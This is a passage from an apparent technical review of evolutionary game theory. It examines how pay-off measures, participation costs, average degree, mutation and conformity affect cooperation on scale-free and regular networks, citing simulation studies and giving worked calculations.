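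The list also includes Antonioni and Tomassini, who nevertheless found that cooperation on networks built to resemble social ones was robust to how pay-offs were computed. Social networks usually contain more triangles than Barabási–Albert networks, and these triangles may protect cooperators even when hubs have no advantage.

### Between the two measures

*Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci, 2007) examined cases between these two extremes by dividing each individual's total pay-off by k^q, where k is the individual's degree. Setting q = 0 gives the total pay-off, and q = 1 gives the pay-off per contact. As q rose, cooperation fell steadily at every temptation to defect between 1 and 2. At q = 1, cooperation was about as common as on regular and random networks.

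Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, used a weighted average instead, with weight w on the total pay-off and 1 − w on the pay-off per contact. Cooperation again declined continuously as w went from 1 to 0. At w = 0, cooperators were practically extinct for every b above 1.2.

A short calculation shows how differently the two schemes treat hubs. Suppose a cooperator with N1 neighbours and a defector with N2 have the same share of cooperating neighbours. In the first scheme, the cooperator earns more if

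N1/N2 > b^(1/(1 − q)),

and in the second if

N1 > bN2 + (b − 1)(1 − w)/w.

The table applies both conditions to a defector with four neighbours at b = 1.5.

| Measure | Degree the cooperator must exceed |
|---|---|
| Total pay-off | 6 |
| Total divided by k^0.5 | 9 |
| Total divided by k^0.8 | 30 |
| Total divided by k^0.9 | 231 |
| Weight of 10 per cent on the total | 10.5 |
| Weight of 1 per cent on the total | 55.5 |
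| Pay-off per contact | No degree is enough |

The largest hub among 10,000 individuals has only about 200 links, which is already too few when pay-off is divided by k^0.9. If total pay-off is instead given a weight of only 1 per cent, about a dozen individuals still have enough links.

This fits what Szolnoki and colleagues found about who cooperated. At b = 1.5, the hubs were the last to give up cooperation as w fell, and they still mostly cooperated when individuals with few links had largely stopped. But the hubs changed strategy far more often at low values of w. A hub that usually cooperates but keeps switching to defection cannot keep its neighbours cooperating for long. Strategies spread mainly from individuals with more links to those with fewer at every w above zero, and in the opposite direction at w = 0.

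Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, saw the same reversal in populations that began with defectors only and gained cooperators by mutation. With pay-offs per contact, only individuals with fewer links converted those with more. (The gap in cooperation between the two measures narrowed as the average degree rose.)

A drawback of total pay-offs is that they make the population depend on a few individuals. Tomassini and colleagues switched the strategies of between one and five hubs after their runs had settled. About a sixth of the prisoner's dilemma runs with total pay-offs did not return to their earlier state. With pay-offs per contact, the switches had no noticeable effect, although at high temptation there was little cooperation before the switches.

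### How averaging changes the game

Dividing by degree also changes how much a cooperator loses and how much its partner gains. Suppose a hub has ten leaves, and a cooperator loses 1 to give its partner 3. With total pay-offs, these amounts are the same for everyone. With pay-offs per contact, a cooperating leaf still loses 1, but it raises the hub's average by only 0.3. The hub loses 0.1 for each leaf it helps, and each leaf gains 3.

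Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, argue that averaging pay-offs over contacts makes individuals play different games depending on their position in the network. Individuals with few links face worse terms, and they are the majority on a scale-free network. Maciejewski and colleagues also prove that, for a large network made up of one hub and its leaves, averaging removes any advantage for cooperation when pay-offs only slightly influence copying.

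### A cost for every interaction

Even when individuals compare total pay-offs, a hub can also lose its advantage if the cost of each contact is high enough. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (2007), Naoki Masuda subtracted a cost h from both players' pay-offs in every game, whether they cooperated or defected. In the weak dilemma, two cooperators then earn 1 − h each, a defector earns b − h from a cooperator, and all other pay-offs are −h.

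Masuda compared Barabási–Albert networks with random networks on which everyone had eight neighbours. Both had 5,000 individuals and an average degree of 8, and half the population cooperated at the start. Masuda used the 2005 imitation rule. Each result is an average over the last 200 of 5,000 generations, from five runs on each of five networks.

The cost h made no difference on the regular networks, where everyone had eight neighbours. On the scale-free networks, cooperation was high when h was below 0.24. At h = 0.3, these networks had more cooperators than the regular ones only for b up to 1.4. At h = 0.6, this held only up to 1.1, and at h = 1 the advantage was gone. In the snowdrift game, the advantage also disappeared at a cost of about 1, but cooperation fell less than in the prisoner's dilemma.

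At b = 1.5, individuals with more links earned more when h was 0.23 and less when it was 0.24. This threshold is surprisingly low, because in a population of cooperators every contact is worth 1 − h, so hubs would be the richest at any cost below 1. It is probably so low because cooperation must first survive the early generations, when defectors gain ground. In a well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators, the average income per game before costs would be x(1.5 − 0.5x), which drops to 0.24 when about 17 per cent cooperate. If cooperation falls that far before the hubs have recovered, each extra contact lowers income, and hubs start copying neighbours with few links.

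When h was 2 or more, about half the population still cooperated after 5,000 generations. This was because individuals with few links were losing less than their neighbours and so kept their starting strategies, some for more than 300,000 generations. Masuda expected the apparent advantage over regular networks to disappear eventually.

The cost at which cooperation fails depends on the rest of the model. In *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025), which used z = 4 and a copying rule with occasional errors, nearly everyone cooperated at b = 1.1 until the cost reached about 0.58. Cooperation then dropped abruptly. This critical cost was lower at higher temptations. Near it, the population alternated between almost full cooperation and a mixture of cooperators and defectors, as in the earlier simulations by Miękisz and colleagues. These switches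 did not become rarer in larger populations, which the study attributes to the hubs, since an error by a single hub can trigger a switch.

### Why adding a constant matters

Masuda's cost amounts to subtracting the same constant from all four pay-offs, which changes the totals of hubs most. If we add a constant c to every pay-off, the gap between individuals x and y becomes

(Py − Px) + c(ky − kx).

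The second term vanishes on a ring, where ky equals kx. It also vanishes when individuals compare pay-offs per contact, because everyone's average rises by c. On a scale-free network with total pay-offs, it favours the individual with more links if c is positive and the one with fewer if c is negative. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2009) sets out this algebra in full. By contrast, multiplying all the pay-offs by a positive number leaves the 2005 rule unchanged, because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor.

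This helps explain why subtracting 0.25 from every pay-off lowered cooperation so much in the 2024 replication. The hub with 100 neighbours needed 17 cooperating neighbours to be worth copying in the baseline game, and 38 after the subtraction.

That threshold does not fully explain the outcome, since everyone defected in the harsher 2024 game even though the hub's threshold was only 29. The subtraction also hurts defecting hubs, so a defecting hub with 100 defecting neighbours now earns −25 instead of zero.

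Tomassini and colleagues found that subtracting 1 from every pay-off in the weak dilemma reduced cooperation, while adding 5 made the outcome unpredictable, with some runs ending in a great deal of cooperation and others in massive defection. With 5 added, a cooperating hub with 50 cooperating neighbours earns 300, but a defecting hub with 61 defecting neighbours earns 305. The defecting hub still earns a lot after its neighbours have copied it, so it has no reason to copy the cooperating hub. The result therefore depends much more on which strategies the largest hubs start with.

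The snowdrift game is just as sensitive to shifts in pay-off. Luthi and colleagues simulated it on networks of 4,900 individuals with z = 4. When they subtracted 1 from every pay-off, scale-free networks seemed to support less cooperation than square lattices. When they added 1, scale-free networks supported no more cooperation than random networks.

As a remedy, they proposed subtracting from each game's pay-off the amount a player could guarantee itself by playing safe, then adding up the results. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, that amount is P. Adding a constant to every pay-off raises P by the same amount, so the constant cancels. In the games they simulated, scale-free networks still favoured cooperation under this measure, though less than with plain totals.

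They also replaced the denominator of the imitation rule, because the original one can, for no good reason, make hubs less likely to switch. In the weak dilemma, suppose a cooperator has three defecting neighbours, each of which has three neighbours, all cooperators. Under the original rule, the cooperator is certain to switch. If it has six such neighbours, its probability of switching is only one half, although it has twice as many equally successful defectors around it.

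Because Santos and colleagues set P = 0, their total pay-offs in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are already the ones that Luthi and colleagues recommend. But zero is not the right value for P in every application. On a network with unequal degrees, setting P = 0 assumes that a link between two defectors is worth the same as no link, because an individual gets zero from a contact it does not have. If such a link wastes time or does harm, P should be negative, and hubs have less of an advantage.

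### Which measure is appropriate

Total pay-offs suit cases in which gains such as food, offspring or money accumulate from many interactions. Pacheco and colleagues interpret the total as reproductive fitness or social success. Luthi and colleagues add that people with many contacts have managed to make and keep them, perhaps through social skill, and that an average does not reflect this. Maciejewski and colleagues prefer totals for comparing networks, because everyone plays the same game only when pay-offs are totalled.

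The case for pay-offs per contact is that time is limited and relationships take effort. Someone with 100 contacts probably sees each one less often than someone with four does. Tomassini and colleagues also object that the Barabási–Albert model lets newcomers form links without effort, so a simulation with total pay-offs places its population on a ready-made network that favours cooperation.

Costly ties do not really justify dividing pay-off by degree, though. Division makes the number of contacts irrelevant, but when each contact has a cost, a hub still gains from every additional link that earns more than it costs. Masuda subtracts a cost for each contact, which represents this better and allows hubs to promote cooperation when the cost is low.

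Limited time is a stronger reason for averaging, but only if it equalises the number of games people play. Suppose each individual starts one game per generation with a random neighbour and also plays whenever a neighbour picks it. Maciejewski and colleagues showed that the expected number of games still rises linearly with degree. If neighbours' degrees are uncorrelated, it is 1 + k/z. At z = 4, someone with 100 neighbours plays about 26 games and someone with four plays two. The hub therefore plays 13 times as many games, compared with 25 times as many if everyone played all their neighbours. It would lose this advantage only if it had to turn down most of the neighbours who wanted to play.

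Maciejewski and colleagues also simulated populations in which games and strategy updates took place in random order. Individuals accumulated pay-offs until they copied someone, then started again from zero. When games were infrequent compared with updates, scale-free networks supported more cooperation than lattices. When games were frequent, the two supported almost the same level of cooperation, because individuals on lattices also came to differ widely in how many games they had played. Those who had played more games by chance were less likely to copy anyone, so they went on accumulating pay-offs while others started again.

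## How average degree changes the advantage

In most of the simulations described so far, individuals had about four neighbours on average. In many real networks they have far more. Each added link brings a network closer to a well-mixed population, where cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dies out.

The advantage of a scale-free network is the share of cooperators on it minus the share on a ring with the same z and b. This advantage can grow even when cooperation falls on both kinds of network. For example, if raising z from 4 to 8 lowered cooperation from 95 to 90 per cent on scale-free networks and from 40 to 5 per cent on rings, the advantage would grow from 55 to 85 percentage points. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, this can happen only at small temptations. At larger ones, cooperators on rings die out, and the advantage equals the level of cooperation on the scale-free network.

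### Results from z = 4 to z = 64

Santos and Pacheco (2005) varied the average degree z from 4 to 64. On rings, cooperation fell steadily as z increased, reaching the well-mixed outcome by z = 64. On Barabási–Albert networks, cooperation first rose with z, then fell quickly to the well-mixed outcome once z passed a critical value that depends on population size.

The advantage therefore grows at first as average degree rises. At small temptations, it grows because scale-free networks gain cooperators while rings lose them. At larger temptations, the rings have no cooperators left, so it grows only because scale-free networks gain them. Far above the critical value, both networks behave like a well-mixed population and the advantage disappears.

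The decline on rings is less obvious than it looks. Consider again a long row of cooperators next to a long row of defectors. Adding up the pay-off gaps across all the links that cross the border shows that cooperators tend to advance if

b < (2z − 1)/(z + 1).

The limit rises from 1.4 at z = 4 to 1.67 at z = 8 and 1.95 at z = 64, so a long row of cooperators is safer when everyone has more neighbours.

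The calculation holds only if the row contains at least z cooperators, and such rows become rarer as z grows. In a population of 10,000 that starts with half of its members cooperating at random, four cooperators stand side by side in about 625 places, and eight do in about 39. The expected number of places is 0.15 for 16 cooperators and practically zero for 64. Neighbourhoods also become more alike as z grows. The share of cooperators among an individual's neighbours typically differs from one half by about 25 percentage points at z = 4, but by only 6 at z = 64. Almost everyone then faces the same mixture, as in a well-mixed population, and defectors earn more.

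### Why more links do not make degrees more equal

The degree distribution of a Barabási–Albert network suggests that additional links do not even out the differences between hubs and other nodes. A common measure of this inequality is the mean of the squared degrees divided by the square of the mean degree. It equals 1 on a ring, where all nodes have the same degree.

The following derivation uses the continuum approximation, which treats degrees as continuous quantities and ignores chance differences in growth. Degrees then run from m to m√N, with d(k) = 2m²/k³. The mean squared degree is

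∫ k² · (2m²/k³) dk = 2m² ln √N = m² ln N,

and the square of the mean degree is (2m)² = 4m². Dividing one by the other gives

(ln N)/4.

The ratio does not depend on m, the number of links per newcomer. For 10,000 individuals it is about 2.3 whether the average degree z is 4 or 40. This means that the neighbours of a randomly chosen individual have, on average, about 2.3 times as many links as the average individual.

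Doubling m doubles every player's degree, so a hub that had ten times as many links as its neighbour still does. A higher z therefore makes it no harder for a cooperator to meet the earlier condition for out-earning a defector in the weak dilemma, which is having more than b times as many links.

Raising the average degree does make hubs more likely to be linked to each other. By the same approximation, the individuals who joined at steps i and j are linked with probability m/(2√(ij)). Those who joined at steps 10 and 20 have about 63 and 45 links at z = 4, and the chance that they are linked rises from 7 per cent at z = 4 to 28 per cent at z = 16. Hubs also share more neighbours, and shared neighbours restarted the spread of cooperation in the earlier example of two linked hubs. When m = 2, about half the population has only two links through which a cooperating hub could reach it, whereas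 everyone has at least four when m = 4.

This is probably part of why cooperation rises with z at first. Ichinose and Sayama offer a related explanation of the 2005 result, which is that more links make it easier for cooperators to form a cluster when half the population cooperates at the start. Nothing in the 2005 model creates new defectors inside a cluster, so the cluster rarely breaks up.

### Where the approximation fails

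The ratio cannot be constant for every z, because when everyone is linked to everyone else, all degrees equal N − 1 and the ratio is 1.

The formula for the largest hub's number of links, m√N, gives impossible values when the average degree z is too high for the population size N. The result reaches N when m = √N, or z = 2√N, which is 200 in a population of 10,000 but only about 63 in a population of 1,000. At z = 64, the formula gives the oldest of 1,000 individuals 1,012 links, although there are only 999 others to link to.

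The formula overstates the hubs' degrees well before that point. It gives the first individual m links at step 1, when nobody else existed. A more realistic start is a group of m + 1 individuals who are all linked to one another. An individual's expected degree then grows in proportion to the square root of the sum of all degrees. That sum rises from m(m + 1) to about 2mN, so the founders end up with about m√(2N/(m + 1)) links each. The table compares the two estimates for a population of 10,000.

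| Average degree | Largest hub by m√N | Founders' links after a realistic start | Founders' links as a multiple of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 163 | 41 |
| 16 | 800 | 377 | 24 |
| 64 | 3,200 | 788 | 12 |

The largest hubs thus become smaller relative to the average, and the inequality ratio also declines, though much more slowly. A step-by-step calculation of the expected squared degrees, from the same start and allowing for chance in who receives links, gives a ratio between 3 and 4 at z = 4 and about 2 at z = 64. Even then, an individual's neighbours have on average about twice as many links as the individual itself. A drop of this size could weaken cooperation, but it hardly explains a rapid fall to the well-mixed outcome.

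### What brings cooperation down

A defecting hub normally loses its pay-off because its neighbours copy it. They have to pick it as a model before they can copy it, and they do so less often when they have more links to choose from.

At z = 4, a hub with ten times the minimum number of links has 20. A neighbour with two links picks this hub in half of all generations, and the hub picks someone with more links than itself in about 10 per cent. At z = 64, a hub with ten times the minimum has 320 links. It still picks someone with more links in about 10 per cent of generations, but a neighbour with 32 links picks the hub in only 3 per cent. Hubs therefore compare themselves with one another as often as before, while the damage a defecting hub does to its surroundings builds up about 16 times more slowly.

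That delay favours defectors. When strategies are first assigned at random, a defecting hub earns b times as much as a cooperating hub with the same degree. The gap reverses as each hub's neighbours come to share its strategy. This happens quickly at low z but takes longer at high z, which gives cooperating hubs more time to copy defecting ones.

Neighbourhoods also overlap more as the average degree z rises. If links are close to random for given degrees, two hubs with ten times the average degree share roughly 23z/N of their neighbours. In a population of N = 10,000, this is about 1 per cent at z = 4 and 15 per cent at z = 64. If one hub cooperates and the other defects, a shared neighbour can follow only one of them, and its choice affects both hubs' incomes. In the limit of complete overlap, all hubs have the same neighbours, a share x of whom cooperate. A cooperating hub with k links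 then earns xk and a defecting one earns bxk, so copying cannot put the cooperator ahead.

Both parts of this account are derivations, and no simulation in the 2005 papers separates their effects. Overlap depends on z/N, so the same average degree does less harm through overlap in a larger population. The time a neighbour takes to pick a given hub depends only on m. Since the critical value varies with population size, overlap is probably part of the cause. If so, the critical value should be higher in larger populations.

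### When cooperators must arise by mutation

Ichinose and Sayama found that, with total pay-offs, cooperation on their scale-free networks declined as z increased from 4 to 16, the opposite of the initial rise.

Their populations of 5,000 individuals began with no cooperators. In each time step, one individual could copy a neighbour under the 2005 rule, and another randomly chosen individual switched strategy with probability 0.005, or about 25 switches per generation of 5,000 steps. They varied b from 1.1 to 2 and averaged over the last 1,000 generations of ten runs. Before each run, they shuffled the links of a Barabási–Albert network while keeping all degrees the same.

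How cooperation starts is a separate problem from how it survives. On Barabási–Albert networks, Pinheiro and colleagues found that cooperators tend to decline when they are rare, so mutation has to supply enough of them in the right places. A lone cooperator earns nothing, while each of its neighbours earns b by exploiting it. Two linked cooperators earn 1 each, which is still less than b. The smallest group from which cooperation can spread is a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours. The middle cooperator earns 2 and can convert a defector that has no other cooperating neighbour.

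A hub can remain a cooperator long enough to gain such a foothold. Suppose a hub with 50 neighbours mutates to cooperation while all of them defect, and none of them has more links than the hub. It copies whichever neighbour it picks with a probability of only b/(50b), or 2 per cent, so it stays a cooperator for about 50 generations on average. Each neighbour mutates about once in 200 generations, so roughly 12 new cooperators appear around the hub during that time. If two of them cooperate at the same moment, the hub earns more than its defecting neighbours, and they begin to copy it.

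At an average degree of z = 8 and with b = 1.2, the invasion took 300 to 400 generations, and little changed afterwards. But when b exceeded about 1.8 at the same average degree, cooperators could fail to take over the hubs, and the hubs no longer helped cooperation.

Ichinose and Sayama attribute the decline as z rises to the number of defectors around each new cooperator. With fewer links, a small cluster touches fewer defectors. The payoffs support this explanation, since a defector that touches two members of the cluster earns 2b, more than the cooperator in the middle, and such defectors are more common on denser networks. Conversion is also slower on denser networks. With b = 1.2, when the hub has two cooperating neighbours, a defector that picks it copies it with probability 0.8/60, or 1.3 per cent. A defector with the minimum number of links picks the hub on average once every two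 generations at z = 4, but only once every eight at z = 16.

Mutation also keeps disturbing cooperation after it has spread, because it makes each hub switch strategy about five times in 1,000 generations, regardless of pay-offs. A hub that switches to defection among cooperators immediately earns a high pay-off, and at high z its neighbours are slow to reduce that pay-off by defecting too.

The difference in starting conditions is therefore a good but incomplete explanation for the disagreement with the 2005 results. Ichinose and Sayama also tried the usual start, with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, and found weaker differences between average degrees, but they did not report that the order reversed. Mutation, shuffled links and updating one individual at a time may each have contributed to the disagreement. Because z was no higher than 16, their simulations also provide little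 evidence about a collapse at high average degrees.

They repeated the test in a dilemma where cooperating has a cost, with T = b and S = 1 − b. The two 2024 games belong to this family. Cooperation survived only near b = 1.1, where z had the same effects as before, and dropped sharply at higher values of b. This fits the 2024 baseline, where cooperation usually failed even from a starting share of 10 per cent.

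### Average degree when hubs have no income advantage

Szolnoki and colleagues found that scale-free networks lose their advantage over regular ones if individuals compare pay-offs per contact. Changing the average degree z may still raise or lower cooperation, but hubs contribute little to that effect.

*Effects of average degree on cooperation in networked evolutionary game* (2006) compared random, scale-free and small-world networks (ring-like networks with a few long-distance links), using pay-offs per contact. Cooperation was highest at an intermediate average degree. Santos and Pacheco found a similar rise and fall with total pay-offs, but hubs cannot explain the peak in the 2006 study, because it also appeared on networks without large hubs.

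Cooperators do badly when individuals have very few links. On a chain where everyone has two neighbours, the last cooperator in a row earns 1/2 per contact and the defector next to it earns b/2, so the cooperator always loses. If everyone has three neighbours, a cooperator can have two cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour. It then earns 2/3 per contact, while a defector linked to no other cooperator earns b/3, so cooperation can spread for any b below 2. With many more links, defectors are linked to many cooperators and the population approaches the well-mixed case.

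In Ichinose and Sayama's simulations with pay-offs per contact, cooperation increased with average degree over the whole range from z = 4 to z = 16. They explain that more links help cooperators meet one another while they are rare, but mainly give defectors more cooperators to exploit once cooperation is common. Populations that start without cooperators go through the decisive early phase while cooperators are rare, which would explain why these simulations show a rise where the 2006 study found a peak.

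Iyer and Killingback took pay-offs from a single random encounter and found a simple pattern. In their donation game, a cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a benefit. They simulated populations of 10,000 for 10,000 generations, starting with half cooperators, and averaged 50 runs. On every kind of network, cooperation gave way to defection once the average degree exceeded roughly

benefit/cost + 1.

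If the benefit is ten times the cost, the critical average degree is about 11. At an average degree of 4, the benefit must be at least three times the cost. Both results are close to a rule derived for weak selection, which requires the benefit divided by the cost to exceed the average degree.

A critical degree also appears in the 2005 results, but the two have different causes. Santos and Pacheco found that cooperation on scale-free networks rises before it collapses, whereas Iyer and Killingback found no rise. Their collapse also came at a similar point on networks where everyone had the same degree. Those networks in fact did slightly better overall than scale-free ones, so the advantage was small and negative. (They compared scale-free networks with randomly linked ones of equal degree, not with rings.)

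Their results extend to the stag hunt, which they modelled as two rowers who each do better if both row, but who risk doing all the work alone. In one version, cooperators must start as more than 60 per cent of a well-mixed population to succeed, so a start with half cooperators would end in defection. On networks with an average degree below about 11, cooperation won from that start. Scale-free networks again had no advantage. However, more links helped cooperation in the stag hunt on the square lattices of Roca and colleagues, because they created triangles.

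| Study | Pay-off compared | Start | Effect of a higher z on scale-free networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and Pacheco, 2005 | Total | Half cooperators | Cooperation rises, then collapses above a critical value |
| Ichinose and Sayama | Total | No cooperators, mutation | Cooperation falls |
| Ichinose and Sayama | Per contact | No cooperators, mutation | Cooperation rises |
| *Effects of average degree on cooperation in networked evolutionary game* | Per contact | – | Cooperation peaks at an intermediate value |
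| Iyer and Killingback | One random encounter | Half cooperators | Cooperation collapses above a critical value |

Only the first two rows concern hubs that earn more because they play more games. Of these, the 2005 design is better for judging how z affects cooperation that is already common, while the design with mutation is better for judging whether cooperation can get started.

### Real networks and changing ties

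The range from 4 to 64 covers many real networks but not all. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) cites average degrees from 2 to 170. Scientists who publish together have about 4 co-authors on average in mathematics, 9 in physics and 15 in biology. Film actors are linked to about 30 others.

Iyer and Killingback ran their donation game on four real-world networks. Cooperation was appreciable on a network of high-energy physicists linked by joint papers and on a map of the internet, both with average degrees a little above 5. There was little cooperation on networks of astrophysicists (average degree 23) and Facebook users in New Orleans (48). Their formula predicts this order, but they based pay-offs on single encounters, so the result does not show how hubs with large total pay-offs would have affected cooperation on the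 same networks.

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts used total pay-offs and concluded that fixed ties alone cannot sustain cooperation on networks with high average degrees, even if degrees are unequal. In their simulations with fixed ties and an average degree of z = 30, 1,000 individuals behaved much like a well-mixed population.

That test does not settle the matter for scale-free networks, because its runs started from random networks on which everyone had exactly 30 neighbours. Without rewiring, the degrees stayed equal, so there were no hubs to help cooperators. The evidence that hubs also fail at high z is the collapse above the critical value, reported in 2005. For a network with 170 contacts per person, that value depends on the size of the population. Hubs would share many of their neighbours in a population of a few thousand but very few in a population of millions, although each person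 would still rarely pick any particular hub as a model.

As a remedy, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts propose letting individuals change their ties. Cooperators and defectors both prefer to be linked to cooperators. If A cooperates and B defects, A therefore wants to end the link and B wants to keep it. The more A earned relative to B, the more likely A is to end the link and replace it with one to a randomly chosen neighbour of B. If both defect, both want to end the link, and the same comparison sets each one's chance of being the one to redirect it. The total number of links stays constant.

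The outcome depends on how fast ties change relative to strategies. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts tested this in the prisoner's dilemma least favourable to cooperation within the range they studied, with T = 2 and S = −1, where the benefit of cooperating is only twice the cost. At an average degree of z = 30, cooperators wiped out defectors when ties changed more than about four times as often as strategies.

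Pay-offs had only a modest influence in these runs. When half of everyone's 30 neighbours cooperate, a defector earns 30 and a cooperator earns nothing, yet a cooperator that picks the defector copies it with a probability of only 0.54, barely above one half. With stronger selection, ties had to change faster.

Hubs formed spontaneously in these populations. Near the critical speed, only a few cooperators survived for a while, and they accumulated many links because everyone sought to connect to them. Degrees were most unequal near this speed. At higher speeds, more cooperators survived and competed for links, so the inequality declined. The order is reversed in the 2005 model, where the hubs exist first and cooperators have to take them over.

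More contacts do not necessarily hurt cooperation when ties can change. *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations* simulated scale-free networks that changed over time, in which each link reduced a cooperator's pay-off. Cooperation was most likely to take over the whole population at an intermediate number of links, and group sizes observed in real populations appeared close to this optimum.

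In the model of Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, by contrast, a higher average degree (z) always made cooperation harder to sustain. As z increased from 10 to 40, individuals had to change their ties faster because each had more links to defectors to replace.

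## Noisy and weakly pay-off biased imitation

The 2005 rule protects cooperating hubs because individuals never copy a neighbour who earned less and never change strategy by chance. That protection weakens if individuals make mistakes, follow the majority or hardly respond to pay-offs.

### Random choices

In *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, Izquierdo and colleagues added noise to their baseline game (T = 1.1875, S = −0.1875) by giving every individual a 1 per cent chance in each generation of ignoring its neighbours and choosing a strategy at random. In the run they show, cooperation on the Barabási–Albert network fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 50 per cent.

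Half of all random choices repeat the strategy an individual already has, so only about one individual in 200 switches by chance in each generation. In a population of cooperators, these switches turn 0.5 per cent of individuals into defectors. The rest of the drop in cooperation must come from others copying the defectors.

A mistake by a hub can spread quickly. Suppose a hub has 100 neighbours, each with one other neighbour, and everyone cooperates. If the hub then defects, it earns 118.75, while each of its neighbours earns 1 − 0.1875, or about 0.81. A neighbour that picks the hub copies it with probability 117.9/137.5, or 0.86. Since each neighbour picks the hub half the time, about 43 defect in the next generation.

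The repair is much slower. The hub picks any particular neighbour only once in 100 generations, so it may take a long time to find a richer cooperator to copy. In a population of 10,000 with z = 4, about 100 individuals have more than 20 links. If they all cooperate, one of them switches by mistake every two generations on average.

Errors are not always this damaging. In the weak dilemma studied by Miękisz and colleagues, almost everyone still cooperated when one update in a thousand was an error, provided links were not too costly.

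### Mutation on different networks

*How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks* (Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama, 2017) compared the effect of such errors across networks. The populations had about 1,000 individuals and an average degree of 4. One individual at a time could copy a neighbour, and it then switched to the opposite strategy with a probability of 1 per cent. This produces twice as many chance switches per update as the noise in the 2024 replication. The table gives the final share of cooperators, averaged over 500 runs.

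| Network | T (S = 1 − T) | Cooperators at the start | Without mutation | With 1 per cent mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barabási–Albert | 1.25 | 80% | 97% | about 48% |
| Barabási–Albert | 1.25 | 20% | 19% | about 48% |
| Equal degrees, random links | 1.005 | 20% or 80% | 58% | 41% |
| Square lattice | 1.005 | 20% or 80% | 55% | 28% |

Ichinose and colleagues conclude that scale-free networks are the most vulnerable to mutation, because cooperation there depends on a few hubs. Cooperation there fell from 97 to 48 per cent, the largest drop in percentage points, but the lattice also lost about half its cooperators. The networks were also compared under different conditions. The dilemma was much harsher on the Barabási–Albert networks, and the parameter that sets how strongly pay-offs affect copying was 100 times smaller there.

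They also conclude that mutation always harms cooperation, which does not fit the second row of the table. Without mutation, 407 of the 500 runs that began with 20 per cent cooperators ended in universal defection and 93 in universal cooperation. With mutation, the average share of cooperators more than doubled, because defection could no longer become permanent. Mutation had likewise allowed cooperation to start in the populations of defectors that Ichinose and Sayama studied earlier.

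On Barabási–Albert networks without mutation, Pinheiro and colleagues' average gradient of selection has a threshold at about 40 per cent cooperators. With 1 per cent mutation, the threshold disappears, and populations with very different initial shares of cooperators reach the same level of cooperation.

That level is close to the 50 per cent that random switching would produce if nobody copied anyone. But hubs still seem to help. The average gradient predicts only 14 per cent cooperators with mutation, about a third of what the simulations gave. Ichinose and colleagues say such errors arise because the gradient depends only on how many individuals cooperate, not on whether they occupy hubs.

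### Following the majority

Individuals may also copy a strategy because it is common. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a public goods game, where the common pot is multiplied by a factor r and then shared equally among all members of the group. Each individual hosts one game for itself and its neighbours, so someone with k neighbours plays in k + 1 groups.

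An individual picks a neighbour at random and copies it with probability

α × (pay-off term) + (1 − α) × (share of the neighbourhood using that neighbour's strategy).

The pay-off term resembles the 2005 rule and is zero if the neighbour earned no more than the individual. The neighbourhood includes the individual itself. Each individual keeps its own value of α throughout a run.

Suppose a cooperating hub earns more than any of its 50 neighbours, 30 of whom defect. If only pay-offs matter, it never changes strategy. With α = 0.5, it picks a defector with probability 0.6 and copies it with probability 0.5 × 30/51, or 0.29, so its chance of switching to defection is about 18 per cent per generation.

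Manfredi and colleagues ran this model on networks of 1,000 individuals with z = 4, half of them cooperators at the start. When pay-offs alone guided copying, everyone on the Barabási–Albert networks cooperated at r = 4 and above. At r = 3 the population alternated between universal defection and high cooperation. When the average α was one half, cooperation was much lower at r = 3 and matched the level without conformity only at r = 5. When the average α was about 0.91, conformity was weak and cooperation changed little.

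Conformity harms cooperation by reversing the direction of influence, so that hubs follow neighbours with few links instead of leading them. It does not favour defection as such, since it also pushes a defecting hub towards cooperation when most of its neighbours cooperate. When the average α was only about 0.09, cooperation settled at around 50 per cent for every r from 3 to 5. All runs with conformity on these networks ended with everyone using the same strategy, so cooperation won about half of them. Strong conformity even allowed some cooperation at r = 2 and below, where cooperation dies out if only pay-offs matter.

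On rings, by contrast, conformity helped cooperators when r was 3 or more. Isolated defectors, who survive by exploiting the cooperators around them, now tended to join the majority. Earlier research on the prisoner's dilemma, which Manfredi and colleagues review, found a similar contrast between regular and unequal networks, and found that the damage on unequal networks could be avoided if individuals with more links conformed less.

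Even without conformity, the advantage of scale-free networks over rings tended to disappear in these simulations, which lasted up to ten million generations. An earlier study of the public goods game had reported that advantage.

### When pay-offs barely matter

Weak selection is the limit in which pay-offs change the chance of being copied only slightly. Most of the theory uses the donation game, with a cost c and a larger benefit b. (From here on, b is this benefit and not the temptation in the weak prisoner's dilemma.)

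An individual with total pay-off P has fitness

F = 1 − w + wP,

where w is close to zero. At each step, one randomly chosen individual gives up its strategy and takes over that of a neighbour, with probability proportional to the neighbour's fitness. Biologists call this death–birth updating, because the neighbours can also represent parents competing to fill the place of an individual that has died.

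The usual test begins with a single cooperator in a random position among defectors. If pay-offs had no effect, its strategy would eventually take over a population of N individuals with probability 1/N. A network "favours" cooperation if the probability is higher than 1/N. This standard is modest, since in a population of 10,000, cooperation can be favoured and still take over in only slightly more than one run in 10,000.

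As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) recount in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, Ohtsuki and colleagues showed in 2006 that a network on which everyone has degree k favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

A short argument shows where the rule comes from. Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the place of a neighbour they share.

1. Because pay-offs hardly matter, strategies spread almost as if individuals copied neighbours at random. Such copying still makes neighbours resemble each other. Among its k − 1 other neighbours, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator than the defector has.
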